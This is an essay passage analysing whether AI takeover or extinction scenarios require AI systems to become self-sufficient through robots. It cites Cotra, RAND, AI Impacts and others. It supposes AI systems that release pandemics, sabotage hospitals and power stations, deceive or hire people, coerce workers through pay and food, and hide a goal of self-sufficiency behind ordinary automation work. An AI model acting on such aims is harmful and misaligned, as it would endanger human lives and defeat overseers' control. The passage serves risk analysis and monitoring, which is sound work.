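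*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine counterarguments to very fast economic growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concludes that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. High confidence that AI systems could keep their infrastructure running without people also seems unwarranted, since that would require automating even the last few jobs.

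### Which threats depend on self-sufficiency

An AI that wanted to kill everyone and keep running afterwards would first have to become self-sufficient. AI Impacts says that killing all humans would be suicide for an AI that still relies on a power grid and supply chain run by people. The lack of capable robots makes such an attack much less likely for now, if the AI cares about its own survival and understands what it depends on.

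Dependence on people might not deter an AI without these motives, or one that people had instructed to cause as much death as possible, but it could still limit the damage. The Sociable, which summarises the RAND report on AI and extinction, says that after releasing a pandemic, an AI would need to find and kill isolated groups of survivors. It would probably lose power before it could finish. A lack of robots therefore makes extinction less likely even in this case, but it does little to stop the pandemic itself from killing billions.

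An AI would not need to be self-sufficient to cause a lesser catastrophe. It could shut down hospitals or power stations through their control systems while people went on maintaining its servers. It might hire or deceive people if it needed someone to act in person. The safeguards against this are secure control systems and people who check suspicious requests, and both would be necessary even if nobody ever built a useful humanoid robot.

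Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Those people could stop working, but they would have to act together, perhaps while the AI systems controlled their pay, communications and food deliveries. Many human rulers have kept power over workers they needed. Lacking a body makes such a takeover less secure but doesn't rule it out.

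Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once people had permanently lost control, an AI would not need to hurry to become self-sufficient. It could have people build the robots that would eventually replace them. The lack of robots would then delay extinction without preventing it, although a long delay would give people more chances to regain control.

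Human rulers might benefit from automation well before AI became self-sufficient. Binder argues that governments have had to take some account of their citizens because they need taxpayers and soldiers. A government with automated factories and weapons would need far fewer taxpayers and soldiers, even if it still employed some people to maintain the machines. A shortage of capable robots also makes this less likely, and the danger would grow gradually as automation spread.

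Cotra suggests watching for AI systems that try to reduce their dependence on people. This would be easiest to spot if an AI acted in secret, for example by buying robots that its owner had not asked for. But companies already have commercial reasons to automate power plants, mines and chip factories. An AI with the goal of becoming self-sufficient might only need to help them, and its work would look the same as that of an AI without that goal.
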